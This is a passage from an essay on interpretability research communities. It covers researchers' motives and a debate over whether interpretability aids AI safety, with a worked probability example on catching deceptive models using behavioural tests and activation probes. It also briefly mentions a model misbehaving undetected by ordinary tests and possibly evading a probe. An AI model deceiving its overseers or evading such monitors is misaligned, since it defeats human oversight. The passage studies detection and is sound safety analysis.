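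Judging by the organizers' other statements, the calls probably understate how much alignment mattered to the founders of the mechanistic workshops. The calls for the early workshops may overstate more than they understate, since the organizers described uses that few of the papers reached.

### People who came for other reasons

Many participants came for reasons other than alignment. One researcher at Actionable Interpretability in 2025, who mostly studies the theory of additive models, admitted that they often did not care whether their work had a practical use. They contrasted alignment with the older purpose of finding problems in data, as Caruana's doctors had done with the asthma pattern. They thought this older work needed more collaboration with experts such as doctors, because those experts can recognize that a pattern is dangerous.

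David Bau, who defends curiosity, likewise wants both to study what thinking is and to make AI safer. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that language researchers and mechanistic researchers have much in common, including "social responsibility, intellectual curiosity, and the possibility of improving our tools". Someone can hold several of these motives at once, so it would be wrong to divide the workshops into one group for safety and another for science.

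### Does interpretability help safety?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much interpretability helps. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite three critical pieces from 2023, by Greenblatt and colleagues, Kross, and Segerie. Orgad and colleagues also cite Greenblatt and colleagues among critics who complain that interpretability has not changed how companies train models, when they release them, or what governments require.

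Nanda answered in the 80,000 Hours interview that no single method has to provide certainty. Developers need "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. If they can establish that an early system isn't sabotaging them, they may be able to trust the next generation more, though Nanda added, "Or maybe not. I don't know, it's really complicated."

Whether another method adds confidence depends on which failures it catches. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive. It runs a behavioural test that every honest model passes, but so do half of deceptive models (all the numbers in this example are invented). The chance that a model is deceptive, given that it passed, is

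p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p = 0.1 is the chance before the test, and m = 0.5 is the share of deceptive models that pass. The result is about 5.3%.

The company then adds a probe on the model's activations, which also misses half of deceptive models. If the probe's misses are unrelated to the test's, only a quarter of deceptive models pass both, and the chance that a model that passes is deceptive falls to about 2.7%. The chance stays at 5.3% if the probe misses the same models as the test, and a company that wrongly assumes the misses are unrelated will then think the risk is about half of what it is.

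The case for interpretability is therefore strongest where behavioural tests are least reliable. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment is good evidence for this, because changing the model's activations revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. But one example does not show how often this happens, or how a model might evade detection by a probe used in its training.

Critics can accept that example and still object to how much effort goes into reverse engineering. Subtracting one direction from a model's activations is fairly simple, and so are probes, which Nanda called a "really boring technique" that works. The success of these methods supports looking inside models, but it doesn't show that safety requires fully understanding how models work. If a cheaper method would catch the same deceptive models, money spent on circuits might do more good elsewhere. An older worry is that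 better understanding will help companies build more powerful systems.

This dispute could directly affect the workshops, because alignment brought in many of the people and some of the money. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought that if the alignment community turned away from mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave the field and some of the funding could disappear, but others would probably keep working as long as there were opaque models to understand.
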